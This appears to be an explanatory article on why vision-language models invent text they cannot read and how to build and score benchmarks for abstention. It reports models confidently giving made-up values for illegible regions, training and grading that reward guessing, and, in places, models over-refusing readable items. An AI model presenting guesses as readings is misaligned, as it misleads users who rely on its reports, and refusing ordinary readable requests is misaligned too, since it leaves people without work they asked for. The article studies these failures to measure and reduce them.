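# Why vision-language models invent details they cannot see, and how to make them say so

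## Why a model writes text it could not read

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to transcribe scans, copy totals from receipts, read charts and describe photographs, and the models do this well when the images are clear. When part of an image is too blurred, small or damaged to read, they often write a specific, plausible answer anyway, with no sign of doubt.

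*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models and four older text-recognition programs on 175 microfilmed pages from an archive in Uruguay. The pages date from the military dictatorship, and most are typewritten. One region of one page contains no recoverable text, but most of the vision-language models whose output the paper reproduces wrote plausible words there. Every model that accepts a prompt had been told not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where the page was unreadable.

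Such text is a confabulation, a specific and plausible answer about image content that the model could not make out. This also happens with everyday documents. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on degraded receipts, invoices and identity cards, and shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, returning values that appear nowhere in the image.

Many papers call this hallucination, but they also use the word for other errors. An early survey, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), applied it to any disagreement between image and text, such as mentioning a laptop that is not in the picture or placing a bicycle on the wrong side of a man. Such errors can occur even when everything in the picture is easy to see. Gardella and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for text that the image contradicts or does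 not support, and count misreading a worn "e" as "c" as an ordinary recognition error. A model can also override legible text, for instance by correcting a misspelled sign. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) separates that from filling a gap.

These errors are harder to tell apart in practice. When a model reports a smudged 8 as a 3, the error is a misreading if the pixels favoured one digit and a confabulation if they were too unclear to tell which digit it was. It is therefore useful to define an unreadable region as a part of the image that is present but too blurred, small, dark or covered for anyone to make out its content from the pixels the model receives. The definition specifies those pixels because the model often receives far fewer than the user sent.

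### From pixels to text

Most services resize a large image before the model processes it. They then cut the image into square patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a smaller network, the projector, converts these into visual tokens, which have the same form as the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model works on. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, describe this as the standard design. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes

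P(next token | visual tokens, question, text written so far)

and the software picks a token from that distribution, often simply the most probable one. The probabilities always sum to 1, so some token always comes out. The design has no separate channel for "nothing legible here". If the model is to say so, the words "I cannot read this" have to beat the digits at the same step.

Patch sizes and limits vary by provider. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models use one visual token per block of 28 × 28 pixels. Recent models cap images at 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens, and older ones at 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. OpenAI's current models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and developers can choose how much to shrink the image. According to Google's *Vision understanding* page, Gemma models offer a budget of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image, and a lower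 budget means a smaller copy of the image.

Suppose a photograph of a receipt is 3,000 pixels wide, and each digit in the total is 24 pixels wide. If an app scales the photograph to 750 pixels wide before sending it, each digit becomes 6 pixels wide, and each pixel in the copy represents a block of 16 in the original. One 28-pixel patch then spans between four and five digits, so a single visual token may have to carry most of the total. An 8 differs from a 3 in the strokes that close its left side. If those strokes were 3 or 4 pixels thick in the photograph, they are about one pixel thick in the copy, and pale where they straddle two pixels.

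Most current settings are gentler than that. For a photograph of 3,000 × 2,250 pixels, the published limits work out roughly as follows.

| Setting | Image after resizing | Width of a 24-pixel digit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | unchanged | 24 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,210 × 1,660 | 18 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 1,830 × 1,375 | 15 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1,269 × 952 | 10 pixels |
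| The app in the example | 750 × 563 | 6 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 × 384 | 4 pixels |

The smallest text a model can read depends on the picture. Tang and Shin asked people to film packaging, books and other printed objects while walking backwards, so that the same words went from legible to illegible within one clip. In these videos, the models' reading began to degrade when text was about 20 pixels tall. On clean, computer-generated eye charts, most of the same models could read text down to about 5 pixels. A printed digit 6 pixels wide is roughly 10 pixels tall, so a model might read the shrunken total correctly in a screenshot but is at risk of misreading it in a handheld photograph.

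Blur in the original photo and detail lost in resizing look alike by the time the image reaches the model. A shaky hand smears each stroke into its neighbours before the camera saves the file, and resizing averages neighbouring pixels afterwards, so both leave a grey smudge where there were strokes. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not receive an image's metadata, so the models can't use it to tell the two apart. The difference matters to the user because cropping the original to the total and sending the crop at full size recovers digits lost in resizing, but not detail the camera failed to record.

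### The language prior

There are two current, compatible explanations for what happens next. The first is that the invented words come from the language prior, the model's strong expectations about what text is likely to say, drawn from its training and the surrounding words. On the usual account, when the pixels are uninformative, the model relies on this prior instead.

Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of the mechanism, although no model computes the product explicitly:

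P(character | image, context) ∝ P(image | character) × P(character | context)

Suppose a receipt reads "14.9" followed by a smudge. Prices often end in 9, so let the context give 9 a probability of 0.60 and 3 a probability of 0.05 (the numbers are invented). If the smudge looks twice as much like a 3 as like a 9, doubling the 3's 0.05 gives 0.10, so 9 is still six times as likely. A sharp image that favoured 3 by a hundred to one would reverse the result. If the smudge fits every digit equally well, the answer depends only on the context. In all three cases the model writes a single digit, with nothing to show how much the image contributed.

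The Uruguayan scans fit this account. Different models wrote different words for the same empty region. Gardella and colleagues take this as a sign that the words came from the models and not from the page. One system, Surya, tended to transcribe ambiguous Spanish words as English ones.

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) test the prior more directly by using text it cannot help predict. They gave DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page into few visual tokens, clean images of ordinary English pages and pages of random letter strings. In the model's smallest mode, precision fell from 88% on English to 20% on random letters. In two larger modes, which use more visual tokens, it fell from 95% to 42% and from 98% to 62%. So the less visual information the model had, the more its accuracy depended on knowing English. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional program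 that recognises text in separate stages, lost only about 5 points and reached 90% on random letters. This comparison relies on one program because the other traditional system tested scored under 10% after its text detector treated the whole page as a single item.

Models may also struggle with random letters simply because the character sequences are unfamiliar. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility after finding a similar contrast on scrambled Ancient Greek and Arabic. The researchers therefore measured how much each output token depended on the image by comparing its probability with and without the image. In Greek, when olmOCR-2-7B replaced a whole word with another real word, the substitution depended less on the image than the model's visual mix-ups did, as expected if it was relying on a language prior. Qwen3-VL-8B's substitutions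 depended more on the image than its visual mix-ups did. A plausible wrong word is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model ignored the page.

The most extreme case is a model that receives no image at all. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models asked about a picture they were not given described one anyway, that these descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images, and that the details tended to imply the chosen answer. Without an image, the models could draw only on their prior and on what the question revealed.

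Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, put a number on the strength of the prior. Their task is to fill a blank in a caption such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They first run the model on the caption alone and note its guess. The score is

prior = P(guess) / (P(guess) + P(correct word))

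with both probabilities taken from the text-only run. If the caption alone gave volleyball 0.45 and soccer 0.05, the score would be 0.9. Across 2,839 captions, a stronger prior went with more errors in all five models they tested. Some of those errors came after the model had answered simple questions about the same picture correctly. Among such cases, accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower where the prior score was 0.99 or more. This is a correlation, and the task does not involve unreadable images. But if the prior can sometimes prevail over a picture whose content the model identified, it should do so more easily over a smudge, and the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues had already listed unclear images as something that makes language priors worse.

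Removing the prior would not fix the problem, because much good reading depends on it. Tang and Shin built their model to use context. For example, "Nutrition Facts" is nearly always followed by "Calories", and a model can read "Dosage" on a medicine bottle even when two of the letters are blurred. A model can also infer some unreadable content from the rest of the image, such as a missing number on a regular chart axis. The same process produces both sound inferences and confabulations, and nothing in the output shows the reader which is which.

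### What training rewards

The prior explains which word a model writes, but not fully why it writes a word at all, since the models in Uruguay could have written "[ilegible]" and most did not. The other explanation is that training seldom presents abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying that the image does not allow an answer, as a good response.

He and colleagues trace this to both training and testing. Pretraining data contain few degraded documents with clear labels. During instruction tuning, developers train a model on example requests and good replies, generally assuming that the text in the image is legible. Until recently, no dedicated tests existed to expose the result. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes the same point about blank and mismatched images. Ordinary training includes no example replies to such images, so the model answers as though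 it had the right picture. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an older parallel, in which training sets of yes-or-no questions about images had mostly "yes" as the answer. Models trained on them said yes to false premises and then explained why.

Even a dataset built for poor images can have this problem. Tang and Shin labelled each of their training videos once, from a sharp early frame, and applied that label to the later, blurrier ones. They acknowledge that a label may therefore include text that a late frame no longer shows, which would reward the model for guessing.

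Reinforcement learning can strengthen the incentive to guess. The model produces answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *HopChain* (2026) gives the standard scoring rule for vision-language models: 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. When the reference is a number, "I cannot read this" scores 0, the same as a wrong number, while a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. The bias toward guessing comes from datasets in which every question has an answer. The same rule would reward the model for saying it cannot read an image if the data included unreadable images with "unreadable" as the reference answer.

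The best experimental evidence comes from text-only models. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) gave models mathematics problems with missing or ambiguous information. Standard reinforcement training could cut the rate at which the models declined these problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored that rate, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which also studies text-only models, warns that reinforcement training can encourage models to invent missing information.

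For images, the argument is still partly a inference from what the datasets contain and how text models respond, though a reasonable one. The 10% result suggests that training can change how readily a model answers, and a model's internal activations may encode that content is missing even when its text doesn't indicate this. But the Uruguayan prompt shows that permission to abstain is often not enough to make a model do so.

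### Why fluent errors slip through

Older character-recognition software worked mostly from the shapes of letters, with little or no language model to override them. Given a smudge, it tended to print something like "T0ta| 1;.~9", which is useless, but which a reader or a spell-checker would notice. Neither would notice an invented "Total 14.99". A reader can catch that error only by checking the image, and the text gives no sign that checking is needed.

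Karamolegkou and colleagues found that when vision-language models got a word wrong, they produced a real word more often than traditional programs did. The researchers warn that such substitutions may be hard to detect and can pass into digital editions and search indexes as faithful text. (The models also make obvious errors, such as repeating a phrase endlessly or inserting Latin letters into a line of Arabic.) In the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced personal names with other personal names and countries with other countries. Most of those passages were legible, so the errors are not confabulation in the strict sense, but they are also hard for a reader to detect. A wrong surname can matter a great deal in a file on human rights abuses, yet it barely changes the overall error rate.

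People are less likely to check the output of a model that is generally accurate. On the median page of that archive, the best vision-language model got about 5% of words wrong, against 25% for DocTR, one of the better traditional programs. DocTR's errors remind its user to check the scan every few words, while a user of the vision-language model may go pages without a reminder. Yet that model's transcription went badly wrong on a few pages, which raised its average character error to 11%, against a median of under 2%.

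## Building and scoring a test for unreadable content

An ordinary accuracy score hides confabulation because most text in a typical test set is legible and the score penalizes an invented surname no more than a misread comma. Measuring confabulation requires images that no longer contain the answer, comparable images that still do, and a score that treats "I can't read this" differently from a wrong answer.

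### What counts as unreadable

Researchers use at least three rules to decide what counts as unreadable. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) built SciFigBench, a test made from charts in scientific papers. They use a context rule, treating a blurred label as unreadable only if nobody could work it out from the rest of the chart. Under a human rule, characters are unreadable if people looking at them cannot identify them, regardless of context. Under a model-error rule, text is unreadable wherever the model under test gets it wrong.

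The rules give different results even on a single receipt. Suppose the receipt lists coffee at 3.50, soup at 6.20 and bread at 2.80. Damp has smeared the total and one digit of the shop's phone number. The soup price is tiny but sharp, and the model being tested reads it as 6.70.

| Region | Context rule | Human rule | Model-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared total | answerable, by addition | unreadable | depends on whether the model adds correctly |
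| Smeared phone digit | unreadable | unreadable | unreadable, unless the model guesses the digit |
| Tiny soup price | answerable | readable | unreadable |

The choice matters most for the total. The three prices add up to 12.50, so a model should answer under the context rule but say that it cannot read the line under the human rule. Both rules are defensible because they suit different questions. A model asked how much the customer paid can reasonably give the sum, but if it is asked to copy the total line exactly and writes 12.50 without comment, it has presented an inference as a reading. Even the sum is only probably right, since the smear could hide a discount or a service charge. Charts raise a similar difficulty. Oamen and colleagues count a bar's hidden value label as recoverable when the axis gives its height, but an axis may show only that the bar is near 14 when the label said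 14.3, so the tester has to decide in advance how close an answer must be.

People who judge whether text is readable also guess characters from context, as models do. Someone who sees "14.9" followed by a smudge will be tempted to write a 9. To limit this guessing, a tester can show two or three annotators only the cropped characters and have each type what they see independently. The crops should come from the resized image that the model receives. Otherwise, annotators may mark a digit as readable when resizing has made it illegible to the model.

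The model-error rule needs only the correct text and no annotators, and developers have built training rewards on it as well as on the human rule. It works badly for comparing models because each model is tested on a different set of "unreadable" items. A model will guess the phone digit correctly about one time in ten, and the rule then counts that digit as readable. If a model misreads the soup price, which any person could read, the rule counts it as unreadable along with the smears.

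A sensible approach is to use the human rule to find characters that nobody can make out, then the context rule to sort those into recoverable and unrecoverable. The results should keep the two groups separate because the model should abstain on unrecoverable items but work out the answer on recoverable ones, preferably mentioning that it did so. Errors on sharp text are ordinary misreadings and belong in neither group.

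### Making the items

Test items are easiest to control when the tester starts with a clean image and destroys one region. SciFigBench starts from 250 charts taken from 187 papers. A text-recognition program, EasyOCR, finds each piece of text and its position. GPT-4o then proposes labels to hide, including some that would be unrecoverable and some that a reader could still infer, for instance by matching colours to a legend. Software blends the chosen label 70% of the way toward grey and applies a heavy Gaussian blur, leaving the rest of the chart intact. Annotators then confirm each target or replace it with a better one, which took about 100 hours. The process produced 228 unrecoverable labels and 215 recoverable ones.

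Other kinds of damage test slightly different things. Shrinking a region and enlarging it again imitates what happens when a service resizes an upload. It also lets the tester make a series of images from legible to unreadable, find the point where a model should stop answering, and check whether it does. Covering a region with a solid box is certain to remove the content, but the box is conspicuous, and a model that detects it may still miss an ordinary smudge. Real bad photographs are closest to what users send, but the tester often doesn't know the true answer unless they have the original object or a sharper picture of it.

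No method of damaging an image guarantees that the answer is gone. In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) altered existing pairs of images and questions in five ways: swapping a noun in the question, negating the question, replacing the image with a similar one, blacking out the relevant object, or pasting another part of the picture over it. At least three crowd workers, from a pool of more than 4,000, then judged whether each question could still be answered, and a majority vote decided the label. Blacking out the object worked best, but 311 of 807 such items in a later count were still labelled "answerable", presumably because the object could be inferred from its surroundings.

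The reference answer can change as well. When workers judged an altered question answerable, they kept the original answer in only 35.7% of cases. In 43.6% they preferred a baseline model's answer to the altered version. A tester who damages an image and keeps the old answer key will therefore mark some good answers wrong.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces VAD-R, a test that pairs unedited natural photographs with questions that cannot be answered from the image, most often because the relevant detail is too small or blocked from view. A language model wrote the questions, and filtering kept 8,357 of an initial 30,386. Of the 4,066 candidates in that pool that were meant to be unanswerable, only 926 passed a second model's check against the image.

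A human expert then reviewed 100 of the test questions and found 93 labels correct, six wrong and one borderline. If that rate holds across the set, a model with perfect judgement would be marked wrong on six or seven of every hundred questions. Differences between models that score in the nineties are therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

Each damaged item also needs a clean version, with the same question about the undamaged image. Without one, a wrong answer about a blurred chart label might only show that the model can't read charts, and a refusal might come from a model that refuses most things. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) value MM-UPD, an older test of unsolvable visual questions, because it pairs solvable and unsolvable versions. This lets them see whether a method that makes a model decline more often also makes it give fewer correct answers.

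Real photographs have no clean original, but a second, sharper photograph of the same object can be used instead. Videos naturally contain such pairs. In Tang and Shin's walking-backwards clips, for example, a sharp early frame can serve as the clean version of a blurred late one.

### Auditing for leaks

Adding a clean twin for each damaged image creates a shortcut if the model should always abstain on the damaged image and answer on the clean one. The model can then get a perfect score by detecting blur anywhere in the picture, without checking whether the blur affects the question. Unanswerable questions can create a similar shortcut in the text if they have a recognisable style.

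He and Chen looked for such leaks in four tests. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question or only the image from each item and recorded its internal activations just before it would have replied. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from those activations whether the item was answerable, and scored it on items outside its training set. Nobody can tell from the question or the image alone whether the image answers the question, so an accurate probe means that the label can be predicted from some other cue.

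| Test and subset | What the probe saw | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from always choosing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, correct option removed | text only | 99.84% | 57.4% |
| TUBench, table cells blanked | image only | 99.67% | 50.0% |
| UNK-VQA, object blacked out | text only | 61.46% | 61.5% |
| VAD-R | text only | 48.22% | 50.0% |
| VAD-R | image only | 47.56% | 50.0% |

MM-UPD makes some questions unsolvable by deleting the correct option from the list, and the altered lists were evidently easy to recognise. TUBench, another test of unanswerable questions, blanks out cells in a table, and the gap shows that the question can't be answered.

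A model could score close to 100% on those tables either by working out whether the question needs the missing cell or by declining whenever any cell is missing. In use, a model that did the latter would refuse to read a clear figure because a different cell was empty, and the test could not have revealed the problem. A leak doesn't prove that a given model exploits it, though. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same tables was only 70.5%, far below the probe's. The danger is greatest for systems trained or tuned on items made the same way, because they will learn the cue.

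A probe's accuracy can make a leak look larger or smaller than it is. The 61.46% for UNK-VQA is exactly what a probe gets by calling every question unanswerable, so it is not evidence of a leak. When He and Chen gave the two classes equal weight, accuracy was 49%. The VAD-R result is less reassuring than it looks, because He and Chen had already used a probe on the same model's activations to remove questions with telltale wording. Another probe of that kind was unlikely to find much. The VAD-R probe was also trained on only 300 questions, while the MM-UPD probes had thousands. Activations from a different model might still reveal a pattern.

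It is better to design the test without the leak. For the receipt, the tester can make two damaged copies, one with the phone number blurred and one with the date blurred, and ask both questions about each copy.

| Question | Copy with blurred phone number | Copy with blurred date |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the phone number?" | should decline | should answer |
| "What is the date?" | should answer | should decline |

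Every image now has one answerable and one unanswerable question, and every question is answerable in one copy and not in the other. A model that uses only the image or only the question therefore has no better than an even chance of guessing whether the question is answerable. The copies also test the model on legible text, since the phone number is intact in the copy whose date is blurred. The undamaged original is still needed, because a visible smudge might make a model cautious about the whole page, and only a comparison with the original would show that.

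A tester who can't train probes can still run simpler checks. They can fit a simple word-count classifier to the questions, or compare image dimensions and file sizes between the two classes, since blurred regions compress well. They can also give a strong model the questions alone and ask it to predict which ones have no answer.

### The measures

Suppose two models take a test with 50 readable and 50 unreadable items, where each readable item is the clean version of an unreadable one. Model A always answers, and gets 48 of the readable items and 4 of the unreadable ones right. Model B declines 5 readable and 40 unreadable items. Of the items it answers, it gets all 45 readable ones and 1 of the 10 unreadable ones right. Neither model expresses any doubt when it gives an answer.

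| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | unreadable items where the model says something is unclear ÷ unreadable items | 0% | 80% |
| Fabrication rate | unreadable items with a specific answer ÷ unreadable items | 100% | 20% |
| Abstention precision | unreadable items declined ÷ all items declined | undefined | 89% |
| Abstention recall | unreadable items declined ÷ unreadable items | 0% | 80% |
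| Abstention F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0% | 84% |
| Over-abstention rate | readable items declined ÷ readable items | 0% | 10% |
| Accuracy on clean twins | clean twins answered correctly ÷ clean twins | 96% | 90% |
| Paired accuracy | pairs with the clean twin right and the damaged one declined ÷ pairs | 0% | 70–80% |
| Coverage | items answered ÷ all items | 100% | 55% |
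| Error | wrong answers ÷ items answered | 48% | 16% |

A reply such as "the label is obscured but appears to be 40" counts as both an admission and a fabrication, so the two rates need not add up to 100%, although they do in this example. Oamen and colleagues therefore have their judge record the two separately, along with whether the specific answer was right. GPT-5.2, for instance, admitted a problem on 8% of the unrecoverable labels in SciFigBench and gave a specific answer on 96%. Admission rate can also exceed abstention recall, because a model that hedges and then guesses has admitted a problem without abstaining.

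A lucky guess still counts as a fabrication. Model A's four correct answers on unreadable items raise its accuracy but do not lower its fabrication rate, because it had no better grounds for them than for its other 46 answers. Correct answers can also help check the items. If several models answer "unreadable" items correctly more often than they could by guessing common values, such as a 9 at the end of a price, the content was probably still visible or recoverable.

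Paired accuracy is a strict measure because a model gets no credit for a pair if it treats both twins alike, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero. Model B's paired accuracy can't be calculated from its totals alone. If the 5 clean twins it declined all belong to pairs in which it also declined the damaged version, it handled 35 pairs correctly. If they all belong to pairs in which it guessed at the damaged version, it handled 40 correctly. The tester has to record results pair by pair to find the exact number.

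Abstention precision depends heavily on the share of items that are unreadable. Making half of them unreadable is convenient for a test but unlike most real work. Among 1,000 receipts with only 20 unreadable totals, model B at the same rates would decline 16 of the 20 and 98 of the 980 readable ones, so its precision would fall from 89% to 14%. Recall, fabrication rate and over-abstention rate don't depend on that share, so they carry over better from a test to a particular use.

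Testers should report coverage (the share of questions answered) alongside error, since a model can lower its error by answering fewer questions. If a model supplies a confidence score, the tester can vary the cut-off and plot error against coverage. Whitehead and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought this approach to questions about images. Models at the time answered over 70% of questions correctly on a standard test, but when they used their own probabilities to decide which questions to answer, they had to decline more than 92% to keep error down to 1%. The tester should choose the cut-off on separate items, as Hasanov and colleagues did, because a cut-off chosen on the test itself will look better than it is.

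Recoverable items need a separate measure. SciFigBench reports the share of specific answers that were correct, which overstates the ability of a model that answers only the easy items. Dividing the number of correct inferences by the total number of recoverable items avoids this problem.

Small tests also leave wide margins of error. Model B declined 40 of 50 unreadable items, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

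### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Model A wins on plain accuracy, 52 to 46. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general fault in how the field grades models. Developers compare finished models with tests that mostly use the same 1-or-0 scoring as reinforcement learning. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, while declining scores 0, so guessing never scores worse than declining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

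They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. Their remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs c points and declining scores 0, the expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. To set a threshold t directly, the tester makes the penalty t / (1 − t). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

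| Penalty for an error | Answer only if more likely right than | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52 | 46 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 37 |
| 3 | 75% | −92 | 19 |
| 9 | 90% | −380 | −35 |

Model B leads once the penalty passes about 0.15. At a penalty of 9, however, even model B scores worse than a model that declines every question and gets 0, because only 84% of model B's answers are right, below the 90% threshold.

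The penalty ought to reflect how much harm an error does compared with the benefit of a correct reading. If a correct reading saves a clerk one minute and an unnoticed error wastes nine, the penalty is 9. Kalai and colleagues accept that no single value suits every use, and propose stating the penalty in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. Whitehead and colleagues had already proposed a similar score for images, called effective reliability. It gives an answer its usual accuracy credit if it is at least partly right, subtracts a penalty if it is wrong, and gives 0 for abstaining.

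The penalty score also depends on the mix of items, so a test with half its items unreadable can lead to choosing the wrong model for a mostly legible archive. On the 1,000 receipts with 20 unreadable totals, model A scores about 885 points and model B about 879 when the penalty is 1. Model B scores lower because it declines so many legible receipts, and it overtakes model A only when the penalty exceeds about 1.1.

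A tester who has labelled the unreadable items can instead give 1 point for declining them. Model A then gets 48 points, if lucky guesses on unreadable items earn nothing, and model B gets 85. The tester doesn't have to choose a penalty, but guessing can still raise a model's score on items that are likely to be labelled readable. The score also depends more on the labelling rule. A model that says it can't read the smeared receipt total gets a point only if the rule counts that total as unreadable.

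### How the wording changes the result

A model may not follow a stated penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the proposal to give 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which produces the same threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested that rule on 12 versions of small open text models, using short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

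Other small changes to the prompt also affected how often the models abstained. They abstained 55% of the time when a line allowed them to say "I don't know" without stating a threshold, and 9% of the time when asked to keep the reply short. These were text models with at most 8 billion parameters, but Moon found a similarly weak response to the threshold in eight other open models of up to 32 billion. According to Moon, the four frontier models in the 2026 paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. It is safer to apply the penalty when scoring, and to treat any effect of stating the penalty in the prompt as a separate result.

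Wording also has a large effect on how models answer questions about images. He and Chen compared asking a question directly with asking, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer it. Average abstention recall for eight open models was 11.4% with the direct question and 78.0% with the yes-or-no version. The two versions measure different abilities, and a user who uploads a receipt and asks for the total relies on the one the direct question measures. SciFigBench therefore uses direct questions, with no hint that the chart has been altered. It also has models describe the whole chart, to test whether they mention the blurred part unprompted.

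An "unanswerable" option in a multiple-choice test gives an even stronger hint. With three ordinary options beside it, a model choosing at random would reach 25% abstention recall. The option must also appear on the readable items, or its presence will reveal which items are unreadable. It helps to run the same items with a plain question, with permission to decline, and with an explicit "unanswerable" option, and to report each result beside accuracy on the clean twins. Moon's 91% shows why the twins matter. When made to answer every question in the wider set, those models were right 35% to 61% of the time, so many of their refusals probably replaced correct answers.

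### Checking the automated judge

Most tests of this kind produce too many free-form replies for people to read, so another language model sorts them into answers and abstentions. Searching for phrases such as "I don't know" takes less compute but is unreliable. Moon compared a language-model judge with a rule that looked for such phrases in the first sentence of a reply. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the judge agreed with human labels 97.1% of the time and the rule 83.8%. For three of the four model families, nearly every abstention lacked a phrase the rule could recognise. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the rule counted 1%.

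A model used as a judge may rank other models well but miss their hallucinations. Oamen and colleagues checked GPT-4o against people who had scored 120 chart descriptions. Its ranking of four models had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking, meaning the two differed by one swap between neighbours. But it scored descriptions 15 points lower than people did on average, and the gap ranged from about 9 points for one model to 26 for another. People marked 30 of the descriptions as containing hallucinated content, while GPT-4o marked only three, two of which were among the 30. An invention can be hard to spot in a long description. Spotting a specific answer to a direct question should be easier, but this result is a reason to verify that as well.

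The judge should also be independent of the models in the test. In VAD-R, Qwen3.6-27B decided which unanswerable questions entered the set, judged the replies to plain questions, and took the test itself. Its 96.7% abstention recall on the yes-or-no version is partly circular because the set contains only questions that it had already rated unanswerable.

To check a judge, people can label a few hundred replies without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. The sample should include every model, and plenty of replies that hedge and then guess, because those are the easiest to misfile. Admissions and fabrications need separate error rates, which the tester can then use to correct the totals:

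true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of real admissions and wrongly flags 5% of replies that contain none. If it flags 8% of all replies, the corrected admission rate is (8 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 3.5%. More than half of the flagged replies would contain no admission.

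## Results when the image cannot answer the question

VizWiz, a dataset that Danna Gurari and colleagues released in 2018, contains about 31,000 questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. Annotators judged a little over a quarter of the questions unanswerable. Poor image quality is part of the reason, since a photographer who can't see the screen can't check for blur, darkness or bad framing. A sharp photograph can also lack the answer, for example if it shows the back of a tin and the question is about the brand on the front.

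The label "unanswerable" covers both cases. He and Chen built training data from VizWiz by taking questions that at least seven of ten annotators had called unanswerable and asking a model to write down what each photograph lacked. Guo and colleagues point out that in many of the unanswerable cases the photograph has little to do with the question, so a model can learn to decline whenever the two seem unrelated. VizWiz is therefore good evidence that real users send such images, but weaker evidence that a model that declines has detected illegible content.

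### Absent objects and impossible animals

Most later tests use artificially created unanswerable questions, few of which involve illegible content. UNK-VQA alters the question or the image, usually so that the two no longer match. MM-UPD removes the correct answer choice, offers choices that don't fit the question, or pairs the question with an unrelated picture.

Early results on UNK-VQA were close to chance. He and Chen list five models, four of them from 2023, that scored between 31% and 55% when asked whether a question was answerable, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When the models had to choose between three answers and an "unanswerable" option, they scored 18% to 27%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the lowest scores may be due to badly formatted replies, which count as wrong.

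*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) used 300 pictures of things that do not exist, such as a mechanical horse, and of fictional figures such as Zeus. Its 1,500 questions asked for facts that nobody could supply even from a perfectly clear picture, such as what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. Every prompt listed phrases such as "It is impossible to answer" and told the model to return the number 5 if its answer resembled them.

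GPT-4o abstained on 48% to 74% of questions, depending on the type of picture, when the prompt also included four wrong answers. Without those answers, it abstained on 69% to 93%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern at lower rates. LLaVA 7B, an older open model, abstained on at most 4% of questions with the wrong answers and at least 95% without them, but it also abstained on 97% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions. The prompt without answers still asked for an "option number", and the only number it mentioned was 5, the option for abstaining. That may explain LLaVA's result and may have inflated the other models' scores.

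### Small details in ordinary photographs

VAD-R comes closer to testing illegibility because its photographs are unedited and the missing evidence is often a detail that the camera did not resolve. Half of its 1,852 questions are unanswerable, and He and Chen split the full set into 1,226 for training, 326 for development and 300 for testing. Counting makes up 44% of the questions, visual attributes such as colour and texture 28%, the position of objects 14%, and text and symbols 14%.

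Each unanswerable question has one or more of six labels for what is missing.

| Evidence gap | Unanswerable questions with this label | Concerns legibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Target too small or too low in resolution | 485 (52%) | yes |
| Target blocked or not visible | 410 (44%) | partly |
| Target outside the frame | 106 (11%) | no |
| Text blurred, faint or incomplete | 103 (11%) | yes |
| Object not in the scene | 88 (10%) | no |
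| Answer needs outside knowledge | 16 (2%) | no |

Two of the gaps directly concern legibility. A target that is in the picture but covered is also unreadable, though a sharper photograph would not help. Many questions in the largest group ask about objects rather than writing. One asks how many objects are reflected in a car's bodywork, but the reflection is too indistinct to count them.

He and Chen tested 11 models on both the plain questions and the yes-or-no version. Eight were open, meaning anyone can download their weights, and three were closed.

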